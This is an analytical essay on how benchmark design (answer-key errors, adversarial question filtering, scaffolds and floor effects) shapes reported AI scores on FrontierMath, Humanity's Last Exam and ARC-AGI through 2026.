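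Epoch AI left 172 of the original 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 unchanged (57%). If correct answers to every faulty problem had been marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 57%. This cap is an inference from the number of corrections, and Epoch AI has not said how many of the faults lowered models' scores.

Scores would flatten as they approached such a cap, however fast the models were improving. GPT-5's 29% and GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% differ by 0.9 in log-odds. As shares of the maximum possible score of 57%, they become 51% and 87%, which differ by 1.9. More than half of the improvement between October 2025 and March 2026 would have been hidden, and it would have appeared all at once when Epoch AI fixed the problems.

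On this assumption, GPT-5.4 Pro would already have been about as good in March as Claude Fable 5 was in June, since both would have solved 87% of the sound problems they attempted. The assumption is probably too strong, because a model can still earn credit on a faulty problem. If a problem's author left out a condition but used it to compute the answer, a model that guesses what the author meant will match the key. A model can also make the same mistake as the author and earn credit for a wrong answer. Some corrections may have changed the wording without changing the answer. The true ceiling was therefore probably somewhat above 57%.

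The audit also found far more faulty problems than Epoch AI had allowed for in its October 2025 estimate. Epoch AI had put the limit for the models of the time at 70%, set aside 10% for faulty problems and concluded that the remaining 20% were probably too hard. But 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 turned out to have errors, and models had already solved 57% at least once. Because those shares add up to 100%, in the extreme case the models had by then solved nearly every sound problem at least once, and the apparent limit on their ability was mostly due to errors in the answer key. More attempts would not have helped GPT-5 on a problem whose key was wrong, and some of the ten problems on which it failed another hundred times may have had wrong keys.

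The estimate was still reasonable for its original purpose of judging how much higher scores could go on the test as it stood, but it was much less reliable for judging how much of the mathematics AI systems could do.

### Signs of real gains on Tier 4

For Tiers 1–3, the corrections could in principle account for the entire rise from GPT-5.4 Pro to Claude Fable 5. Tier 4 allows a stricter test because Epoch AI corrected fewer of its problems. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 of 48. If none of those 18 were among the seven problems removed, and it had gained credit for all 12 corrected problems, its score would be 30 out of 41 (73%), still below the 36 that Claude Fable 5 solved.

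The corrections can't explain the difference of at least six problems, though chance could explain some of it. The same calculation gives the Google system, which scored 48%, at most 35 out of 41, only one fewer than Claude Fable 5. So the evidence of a real gain in June is good for single models but weak if one counts systems of agents. GPT-6 Astra's 40 out of 41 in September is above all of these limits.

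The number of problems solved at least once also grew by more than the corrections can explain. In March 2026, 28 of the 48 problems were unsolved. Even if all seven removed problems were among them, 21 remained, and at most 12 of those had needed correction. 量子位 reports that by September, models had solved every problem on the corrected test at least once. At least nine of the problems that models first solved in those six months therefore had no known fault. Models may have solved some of these only because Epoch AI and others made more attempts, but the attempts on Tiers 1–3 had shown sharply diminishing returns.

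GPT-6 Astra solved the last one, which was by Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University. Models had solved two of Pantone's other problems by early 2026, but with numerical shortcuts that Pantone had not intended. This time, Pantone found the model's solution quite close to the intended one. The result shows that a model could now solve a problem on which shortcuts had failed, though models may still have used shortcuts elsewhere on the test. Other authors had reported similar results in January. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by the topologist Joel Hass, Hass suggested a harder version, and the model solved that as well.

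Prior access to the problems could also have raised scores, at least for OpenAI's models, but it is unlikely to explain much of the rise. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has all the problem statements in Tiers 1–3, the solutions to most of them, and 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems with their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the other 20. If access had helped OpenAI's models, they should have done better on the 28, but GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of those and 50% of the withheld 20. GPT-5.4 Pro also did better on the withheld problems. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Claude Fable 5 also scored high, and its developer did not have this access.

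### FrontierMath Erdős

On September 1, 2026, with the older tiers nearly saturated, Epoch AI launched a new benchmark on which most models score zero. FrontierMath Erdős has 68 conjectures that were unsolved in August 2026, all posed or popularized by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 open ones for their interest and apparent difficulty. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

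This format avoids two of the older benchmark's problems. It has no answer key that could be wrong, although someone could still mistranslate a conjecture into Lean, and a model can't earn credit by relying on an unproved assumption. Scoring is still all-or-nothing, and the standard is higher because a model must also formalize its argument, which can be most of the work. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's problems, the unit distance conjecture, the written proof was 18 pages long and a later Lean version was 1.2 million lines. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability.

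Epoch AI tested five models. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%, while GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and two versions of Claude Fable solved none. A model with a true success rate of up to about 4% could plausibly score zero, so the scores alone are weak evidence that GPT-6 Astra is better than the others. They also show no difference among the other four, although GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than GPT-5.5.

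Larger budgets revealed some ability below the benchmark's floor. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes further attempts by GPT-6 Astra that do not count toward its score. The model solved the same two conjectures again every time it tried, ten solutions in all, and solved three more in some attempts but not others. Each solution to those three cost between $363 and $1,384, above the benchmark's $300 limit, so none would have counted. If the price of running such a model fell by four-fifths, all three would fit within the budget, and the expected score could rise even if the model knew no more mathematics. Solving all five conjectures took over $220,000 of computation across all attempts, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

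Outside the official test, the number of solved problems grew much faster. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems (25%) by October 29. Many of the solutions came in October, when OpenAI published more than 700 proofs at once. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the company's results to an unreleased internal model. Nobody limited the budget or the number of attempts, so the 25% is not a benchmark score. But as with o3 in December 2024, a developer using its own model and setup got far better results than Epoch AI could measure with released models under fixed conditions.

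Scores on the new benchmark could also rise unevenly because of how Bloom chose the problems. Seven of them concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. A single new insight that settled all seven would raise a score by ten points, though Adamczewski and Bloom would be surprised if that happened. Three other conjectures concern the same unknown number, the fewest colors needed to color a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and each conjecture proposes one of those values, so a proof of any one would disprove the other two. Bloom also set no upper limit on difficulty, so some of the 68 problems may remain unsolved long after models have solved the rest.

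## Humanity's Last Exam and the filtering of questions

Benchmark makers can get low launch scores by writing very hard questions, as the FrontierMath contributors did, or by collecting many questions and discarding the ones that current models answer correctly. Humanity's Last Exam used both methods. Discarding questions this way lowers the scores of the models used for the check more than those of any other model, so the next model tested may score higher without being any better.

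### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

In the fall of 2024, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI asked experts for original questions with short, checkable answers. They offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. The exam's paper in *Nature*, by Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2026), *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, describes how they narrowed down the submissions:

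- Before anyone could submit a question, a panel of models tried to answer it. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 tried every question, and o1-mini and o1-preview also tried those without images. The organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts.
- About 13,000 questions defeated the panel and went to reviewers with graduate degrees.
- Reviewers helped contributors improve the questions, which left about 6,000 candidates.
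- Organizers and expert reviewers approved the 2,500 questions that now form the public exam, along with a private set for detecting models that had trained on the public one.

Some of the 70,000 attempts were probably revisions of earlier ones. When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organizers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for example by adding answer options. A contributor could therefore keep adjusting a question until the models failed.

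The exam came out on January 23, 2025, with 3,000 questions, according to Phan and colleagues. By April 3 the organizers had removed errors that readers reported and questions that were easy to look up online. They replaced some of the removed questions with others from a reserve pool and fixed the total at 2,500. Models scored about the same on the old and new versions.

A question with an exact answer was rejected if any model on the panel answered it correctly. The rule for multiple-choice questions was looser, because a model can guess. According to the main text of the *Nature* paper, the models had to do worse on average than random guessing, but according to its methods section, at most one model could be right.

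The two versions of the rule can give different results. With five options, random guessing is right 20% of the time. If one of six models answers correctly, accuracy is 17%, and the question passes under either version. If one of the four models tested on a question with an image answers correctly, accuracy is 25%, and the question passes only under the version in the methods section. Both versions favor questions with a wrong option that models tend to choose, and someone choosing at random may do better than the panel on such questions.

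### Why the panel did not score zero

When Phan and colleagues tested the panel models on the finished exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. The models would have scored zero on every exact-answer question if they had repeated their earlier answers. Phan and colleagues explain that models answer inconsistently and sometimes get a question right after failing it earlier. The researchers kept such questions instead of filtering again.

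Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If a school gives extra lessons to the pupils with the lowest marks on one test, some of those pupils will have had a bad day, and their marks will go up next time whether or not the lessons help. Similarly, the filter kept some questions only because the panel happened to answer them wrong. This is one reason the organizers warn about small changes in scores near zero.

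The filter can also make models look overconfident. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence for each of its answers to 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, so its confidence matches its accuracy. If the organizers keep only the 100 questions it got wrong, and it repeats its answers, its stated confidence will still be 90% but its accuracy will be zero. Phan and colleagues found that the panel models' confidence was far above their accuracy and interpreted this as a failure to recognize uncertainty, but part of the gap probably comes from the filter.

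### A jump without a gain in ability

A made-up example shows how much filtering could affect scores. Five models try a pool of 1,000 questions. Half of the questions are too hard for any of the models, and each model has a 30% chance of solving each of the other 500. Each model would score 15% on the whole pool.

The organizers keep only the questions that all five panel models fail. For a question the models can solve, the chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so 84 of those questions remain, along with the 500 that the panel can't solve. The organizers then retest one panel model and test a new one. The new model would also score 15% on the whole pool, but its strengths are unrelated to the panel's, so it has a 15% chance of answering a question from either group correctly.

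| Questions | In the pool | Kept | Panel model gets right | New model gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel can sometimes solve | 500 | 84 | 25 | 13 |
| Panel can never solve | 500 | 500 | 0 | 75 |
| Total | 1,000 | 584 | 25 (4%) | 88 (15%) |

The score more than triples, although the two models are equally able. The new model scores higher only because nobody removed the questions it could answer. The gain is 1.4 in log-odds, which would take about eight months at the steady rate of progress in the earlier example.

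The real panel eliminated about 81% of attempts, compared with 42% of questions in this example. Suppose instead that 16% of the pool is impossible for the panel and that each model solves every other question half the time. About 19% of the questions would then survive, as in the real exam, and a panel model would score 7% on a fresh attempt, within the range of the real launch scores. The same model would have scored 42% on the unfiltered pool, and a new model of equal ability but unrelated strengths would score 42% on the exam.

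So filtering alone could in principle produce a bigger jump than the rise from o1's 8.0% to GPT-5's 25.3%. But these examples depend heavily on the assumption that the new model's strengths are unrelated to the panel's. Developers train language models on much of the same text with similar methods, and the models tend to get the same questions wrong. In the first example, a new model with exactly the panel's strengths would score 4%, and there would be no jump. A model halfway between these two cases, with a 22.5% chance of solving each question the panel can sometimes solve and a 7.5% chance of solving each of the rest, would score about 10%.

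### Models outside the filter

Several models from around the launch were not on the panel, so their scores help show how much the filter mattered. Most of the scores below are from Phan and colleagues, and Claude 4 Sonnet's is from the *Nature* paper.

| Model | On the panel? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
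| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | No | 7.8% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini, high setting (text questions only) | No | 13.4% |

If the filter had put the panel at a large disadvantage, models of similar ability outside it should have scored much higher. Grok 2, which was about as good as GPT-4o on older benchmarks, scored only 0.3 points higher than GPT-4o and lower than the panel's other two non-reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 was close to o1 on other mathematics and science tests and scored only half a point higher than o1, well within the margin of error of more than a point on each score. Claude 4 Sonnet scored slightly below o1, even though Anthropic released it four months after the exam.

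Only o3-mini was clearly ahead, by about five points. The filter probably does not explain most of that lead, because o3-mini succeeded o1-mini, which was on the panel for text questions and probably had similar weaknesses. Better mathematical reasoning could account for much of the difference, since mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. The real models' strengths therefore seem to have overlapped so much that being outside the filter added a few points at most.

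### The rise since launch

The main scores from the launch onward are:

| Date | Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | GPT-4o | 2.7% | |
| Early 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% | |
| Fall 2026 | Best on Scale AI's leaderboard | 54.8% | |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | | 74.2% |

Phan and colleagues describe the leaderboard scores, which come from plain prompts without tools. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, but there is no launch score with tools to compare it with. A chart that runs from o1's 8.0% to this 74.2% would therefore make the benefit of the tools look like progress in the models.

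In early 2025 the organizers filtered the questions a second time. They looked for questions that a model answered correctly with web search but not without it, then removed those whose answers were easy to find. The remaining questions were thus unusually hard for the search tools of that time, and a later search system might do better partly because nobody had used it to choose the questions. The exam's questions and answers are also public, so a model with web search might find them.

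For scores without tools, the models outside the panel allow a rough estimate of how much the filter contributed to the rise from o1 to GPT-5, which is 1.4 in log-odds. If DeepSeek-R1's score is a better starting point than o1's because DeepSeek-R1 was not on the panel, the filter accounts for about 5% of the rise. If o3-mini's score is the better starting point for the same reason, the filter accounts for about 42%, but this assumes that o3-mini was no better than o1 and scored higher only because it was not on the panel.

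The later rise, from 25.3% to 54.8%, is another 1.3 in log-odds. The panel's disadvantage can explain little of it, because neither GPT-5 nor the models that overtook it were on the panel. For the whole rise from o1's score to 54.8%, the same two estimates of the share explained by this disadvantage are about 3% and 22%. The true share is probably close to the lower estimate, since DeepSeek-R1 is the closer match for o1.

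But filtering also sets the score at which the curve starts. Suppose o1 could have solved three-quarters of the 57,000 rejected attempts and the best model of fall 2026 could solve all of them. Suppose both would also do as well on the 13,000 surviving questions as they did on the exam. On the whole pool, o1 would have scored about 63% and the newer model about 92%. That 29-point rise would have looked much less dramatic than the exam's rise from 8% to 55%. The models would have improved just as much, but removing the questions o1 could already answer would make it look as if AI had started from almost nothing.

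Some of the rise could also come from training on the exam itself. The *Nature* paper lists later models separately because their developers could see the public questions. The organizers keep a private set of questions to check for such training, but the leaderboard doesn't show scores on that set.

### Wrong answers that pass the filter

A question with a wrong answer in the key almost always passes this kind of filter, because even a model that solves it correctly is marked wrong. Filtering by model failure therefore raises the share of faulty questions. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys, nearly all of those 3,500 would have been among the 13,000 that the models were marked as getting wrong, and would have made up about 27% of them. Even an error rate of 3% would have grown to about 16%.

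Reviewers could remove some of these questions, but Phan and colleagues allowed them to skip fully verifying a solution if it would take more than five minutes. In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organization that builds AI for science, examined the biology and chemistry questions with human reviewers and an AI system that searched the literature. It concluded that about 29% had incorrect or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions it had checked.

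The exam's organizers found a lower rate in their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, where experts disputed about 18%. The figure would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to count a question as disputed, a rule the organizers say is close to FutureHouse's method. They argue that one reviewer can easily miss something important, such as a decades-old paper that supports the answer. For the whole public exam, they estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4%, based on a sample of 200 questions, with a margin of error of about five points.

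Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models, carried out a larger audit, *HLE-Verified*. They accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not determine whether the other 689 were valid. A question could be left uncertain simply because no suitable expert was available, so more than 668 of the original questions may have had correct answers.

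Eight leading models scored an average of 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised version of the exam than on the original. On questions where the original wording or answer was wrong, the average gain was 30 to 40 points. If those questions produced all of the overall gain, they make up roughly a quarter of the exam.

The revision may have biased the exam in the opposite direction from the original filter. As one of their checks, Zhai and colleagues had several models attempt each question eight times and looked for consistent disagreement with the answer key. Experts made the final decisions, but if they favored answers the models agreed on, models' scores on the revised exam would be too high.

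As with FrontierMath, errors in the answer key lower the ceiling on scores, to about 85% if 15% of the answers are wrong and about 75% if 25% are. If the ceiling is 75%, Claude Fable 5.2's score of 74.2% with tools would mean that it correctly answered nearly every question whose keyed answer is right. The true ceiling may well be higher, partly because some of the disputed answers are probably right.

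GPT-5's score is 34% of a 75% maximum, and the 54.8% score is 73% of it. On this scale, the gain between them is 1.7 in log-odds instead of 1.3. Errors in the answer key therefore can't explain why scores rose so steeply after GPT-5, and they may have made the rise look smaller than it was.

### HLE-Diamond and other revised tests

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since produced HLE-Diamond, a refined version of the exam with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, replaced the original exam with HLE-Diamond in its overall index in October 2026. Each model gets one attempt per question and no tools (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*). Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%, GPT-6 Astra 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 60%.

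These scores aren't directly comparable with those on the original exam. The 68% on HLE-Diamond is 13 points above the best score on Scale AI's leaderboard, but the questions and the balance of subjects are different, so part of the gap may come from the exam rather than the models. The new version shows more clearly where the models fall short. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both got 78% of the reasoning questions right, but only 58% and 50% of the knowledge questions. A single score for the whole exam would hide how much closer reasoning is to saturation. Web search would probably help more with the knowledge questions, which is another reason to report scores with and without tools separately.

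HLE-Diamond can also still separate models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 37%, far behind the leaders.

The organizers have also started filtering again. In September 2026 they updated HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that they revise over time, and replaced some easy questions with harder ones from their reserve. These replacements alone may lower models' scores, so a chart that switches from the original exam to the update could show a slowdown, or even a decline, while the models are still improving.

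Artificial Analysis did something similar with CritPt, a test of 70 research-level physics questions, when it dropped the 30 that seven leading models had each solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40. If it can also solve the 30 easy ones, it would score 84% on the full test. Luck played almost no part in this filtering, because Artificial Analysis removed a question only if all 35 answers were correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a question could be eliminated because of one lucky answer or kept because of one unlucky round.

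## ARC-AGI and the wider record of benchmark launches

ARC-AGI keeps puzzles that people can solve, whereas Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that models failed. The ARC-AGI puzzles also need no specialist knowledge, so obscure facts and wrong answer keys are unlikely to explain a low score. Models started near the floor on all three versions, so their later gains can be compared.

### From puzzles to games

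In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, each puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of colored grids. An unstated rule, such as "every object falls to the bottom", turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test taker then gets a new grid and has two attempts to draw the result of applying the same rule.

*ARC Prize 2025* reports that two people tried the private puzzles of version 1 and scored 97% and 98%. For version 2, the ARC Prize Foundation had 407 people try candidate puzzles and dropped any that fewer than two of them solved. *ARC-AGI-2* reports that 75% of attempts on the remaining puzzles succeeded. "Solvable by humans" therefore means that at least two people solved each puzzle, not that a typical person would solve them all. Even 75% is probably a little high for new test takers, because the foundation kept puzzles on which these particular people had done well. Humanity's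 Last Exam filtered in the opposite direction, keeping questions that the models used for screening had failed.

Version 3 consists of short games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, can press a few keys or click, and must work out both the rules and the goal without instructions. The foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 people and considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter with it.

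The scoring is also new. For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a typical successful person takes by the number the model takes, then squares the result. A model that needs twice as many actions as the person earns 25% of the credit, and one that needs five times as many earns 4%. The foundation stops the run at that point. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level counts for a fifteenth of the score and the last for a third. A model that finished only the first level of every such game, taking twice as many actions as the person, would score 1.7%.

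Squaring alone could produce a steep rise. A model that already finished every level would go from 4% to 100% by cutting its moves from five times the human count to the same number. That doesn't seem to be what happened. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a nearly binary pattern, in which leading models play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. Their scores depend mostly on which levels they have worked out.

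### Five slow years

Scores on the first version of ARC-AGI rose slowly. The winning program in the 2020 contest scored 20%, and four years later the best score was 33%, a gain of 0.7 in log-odds. The steadily improving models in the earlier worked example would gain that much in about four months.

A floor effect can't explain this slow progress, because 20% is well above the floor. The systems were mostly hand-written search programs, and they improved slowly. Among language models, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020. By 2024, with a plain prompt, GPT-4o scored 5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14% and the reasoning model o1-preview 18%, according to Chollet and colleagues. A chart of the best score of any system doesn't show this climb, because hand-written search programs scored higher than all three.

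The best score on ARC-AGI rose from 33% to 55.5% during a five-month contest in 2024. The leading team, MindsAI, used test-time training, in which a model trains briefly on each puzzle's example pairs before answering it.

### o3 in December 2024

A month after the contest closed, the foundation tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on a separate set of 100 hidden puzzles that it uses for commercial models. The preview scored 76% at low compute and 88% at high compute. *ARC-AGI-2* estimates the cost per puzzle at $200 for the low setting and $20,000 for the high one, so spending 100 times as much raised the score by 12 points, or 0.8 in log-odds.

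The model that OpenAI released in April 2025 did worse. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At medium, it failed to return seven of the hundred answers. These counted as wrong, so its score could have been as high as 60%. At the high setting, it answered only 37 puzzles, and ARC Prize left that result off the leaderboard.

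OpenAI told the foundation that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, had less computation available, and was tuned for chat. The preview's training data had also included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. Those puzzles could all have been public, since 800 of the 1,000 are, and contest teams trained on public puzzles too. But this training makes the preview hard to compare with models whose developers did not train them for the test. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each change contributed to the drop in score. o3's score on FrontierMath also fell between preview and release.

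The rise from o1-preview's 18% to 76% is 2.7 in log-odds, and the rise from 18% to the 53% scored by a model that the public could use is 1.6. The publicly available model's gain was therefore about three-fifths as large.

The foundation thinks o3 marked a real change in method. Its best argument is that base models (language models without extended reasoning) improved little on ARC-AGI between 2020 and early 2024, even though developers scaled them up more than 10,000-fold. *ARC-AGI-3* adds that the newest base models still did poorly on version 1 in March 2026. A floor can hide steady improvement for a while, but steadily improving base models should have risen above it by then. Chollet and colleagues report a similar divide among contest systems that predicted the answer grid directly. None scored above 11% unless it adapted to each puzzle, while the prizewinning entry with test-time training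 scored 53.5%.

There is also good evidence that the low scores hid some of what the models could do. Ryan Greenblatt took GPT-4o, which scored 5% with a plain prompt, and had it write thousands of short Python programs for each puzzle. Software ran the programs on the example pairs and selected those that performed best. This system scored 43% on the same hidden puzzles. The gain is 2.7 in log-odds, as large as the gain from o1-preview to the o3 preview, even though the system still used GPT-4o.

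Brute-force search could also solve more puzzles than the top score in the 2020 contest indicated. The best single entry solved 20% of the private puzzles, but all the entries combined could solve 49%.

By 2024 a language model could already produce the right rule for many puzzles, if only once in a great many tries, but it couldn't identify which try was right. Greenblatt solved this by using a program to test each guess against the puzzle's example pairs. o3 worked without this outside help, which was a change in method, but it built on an existing ability that plain prompting had failed to show.

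The size of the jump also depends on the starting point. Another entrant, Jeremy Berman, had reached 53.6% on the same hidden puzzles before o3. The rise from his score to o3's 76% is 1.0 in log-odds, well under half the rise from o1-preview's score.

### Back to the floor in 2025

Version 2 kept the format of version 1 but made the puzzles harder to solve by brute-force search, often by combining several rules. The foundation tested the same systems on both:

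| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| ARChitects (2024 contest winner) | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| o3, medium | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| o4-mini, medium | 41.8% | 2.4% |
| o3-mini, high | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| o1-pro, low | 23.3% | 0.9% |
| Claude 3.7 | 21.2% | 0.9% |
| Icecuber (2020 contest winner) | 17.0% | 1.6% |

ARC-AGI-2 shows about as clear a floor effect as real benchmarks offer. The seven systems' scores span 39 points on ARC-AGI-1 but only two points on ARC-AGI-2. With 120 hidden puzzles, two points is a difference of two or three puzzles. A search program from 2020 scores higher than two large language models from 2025.

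The climb was fast:

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Best on the first leaderboard | 3.0% | |
| Nov. 2025 | Contest winner | 24% | |
| Dec. 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Dec. 2025 | Poetiq's system, using Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30 |
| Feb. 2026 | Johan Land's search system | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| Early 2026 | Best score | 84.6% | |
| Dec. 2026 | Contest winner | 91.25% | |

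The two December 2025 scores come from ARC Prize (2025), and the February score comes from *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026). The step from 37.6% to 54% reflects a change from one model on its own to a system that repeatedly refines a model's answers, at about fourteen times the price. On a chart of records, the same step would look like a new model.

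The contest scores are easier to compare because entries in both years had to run offline on limited hardware. The winning score rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in thirteen months (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026), a gain of 3.5 in log-odds. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, who built the system that scored 91.25%, won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize for it.

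Better open models probably account for part of this. The 2025 winners used a model with 4 billion parameters. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a 2026 entry that compressed a 176-billion-parameter model to fit on four modest graphics processors and had several copies write and test programs. The entry scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. Frieder credits many complementary choices rather than any single one.

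The other suspected cause is practice on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The foundation believes this happened with both early versions of ARC-AGI, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence comes from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained only grids of numbers and did not mention ARC-AGI, but in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colors ARC-AGI files use for those numbers.

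That shows familiarity with the format, not knowledge of the hidden answers. But Faisal also reports that a model of just 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. Broad ability can't explain the score of such a narrow model, which came close to Claude Opus 4.5's score from a year earlier, though on different puzzles. Specialization alone can therefore raise a score from 3% into the thirties. The scores don't show whether the leading commercial models improved that way. Land's system did almost as well on hidden puzzles as on public ones (72.9% against 76.1%), but so would a model trained on millions of similar puzzles, since the foundation matched the two sets in difficulty.

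### The third launch

The next floor effect came partly from the choice of games. In the summer of 2025 the foundation held a preview contest with three hidden games. The winning entry, a small network that learned which actions change the screen, scored 12.58%. The foundation used the preview to guide the final design, and made the hidden games considerably harder than the public ones. It also required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. When the full set appeared in March 2026, the best of four leading models scored 0.50%.

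For a while newer models did no better on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* puts GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%, below its predecessor's 0.50%. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% by December.

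These scores come from the foundation's standard scaffold, which keeps the notes a model writes for itself from move to move but discards its private reasoning. OpenAI objected to this in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and condense long histories, the model's scores tripled. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

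The foundation now reports scores under both the standard scaffold and one that preserves the model's reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored up to 99.9% with its reasoning preserved. At the low reasoning setting, it scored 17.5% under the standard scaffold and 98.0% with its reasoning preserved, a gap that would look like a major breakthrough if it separated two models.

But the scaffold doesn't explain the rise from July to September, because the score rose under both conditions. With the standard scaffold, it went from 7.78% to 62.7%. If the tripling that OpenAI reported also holds for the hidden games, GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored about 23% with its reasoning preserved, compared with at least 96.7% for GPT-6 Astra at every setting. The foundation describes a "step-function change" in capability. Practice on similar games may have helped, though the foundation designed the hidden games to be unlike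 the 25 public ones.

The near-zero scores in March are harder to interpret. Researchers at Duke University built a scaffold that let a model search its own history with code. The scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The model could play the first game given the right software, much as GPT-4o had an ability that plain prompting did not bring out, but it may have been truly unable to play the second. The official launch score does not distinguish between these two cases.

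The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, aimed at tasks that require new ideas. If models start near zero again, the launch will extend a stepped pattern of scores that steady progress can produce.

### How quickly hard benchmarks fall

Some of the benchmarks discussed so far crossed 50% much sooner than others:

| Benchmark | Launch | 50% or more by | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
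| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Nov. 2024 | about 5 years |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | Nov. 2024 | Mar. 2026 | 16 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Jan. 2025 | Fall 2026 | under 2 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Mar. 2025 | Dec. 2025 | about 9 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard scaffold | Mar. 2026 | Sept. 2026 | about 5 months |

The three ARC-AGI versions in this table suggest acceleration, since the foundation tried to make each new version harder and each lasted less time than the one before. They don't prove it, because attention to the benchmark also grew. In its first years ARC-AGI had contests with prizes of $20,000 to $100,000, and by the end of 2025 four major developers were reporting their scores on it when they released models.

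A bigger problem is how these benchmarks got into the table. People write about hard benchmarks whose scores rise quickly. A benchmark on which models score 2% at launch and 4% two years later gets little coverage, and developers have no reason to advertise the result. Suppose that forty hard benchmarks appear in one year, and that within the next year scores pass 50% on ten of them, reach 20% on another ten and stay near zero on the other twenty. Someone who hears only about the first ten will conclude that models pass 50% on hard benchmarks within a year, when they did so on only a quarter of them. ARC-AGI-1 got coverage despite its low scores because Chollet and the prize organizers kept drawing attention to them.

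A systematic sample of benchmarks would help show how fast scores leave the floor. The study by Akhtar and colleagues, which classed 29 of 60 benchmarks as highly saturated, comes closest. But it uses snapshots of the top five scores on each benchmark, which show how many benchmarks no longer separate the best models and can't show that speed.

The selection also favors benchmarks that models can do. Many of the 60 came from developers' reports, and a benchmark from that source had to appear in at least five reports. A benchmark on which every model scored zero would rarely qualify.

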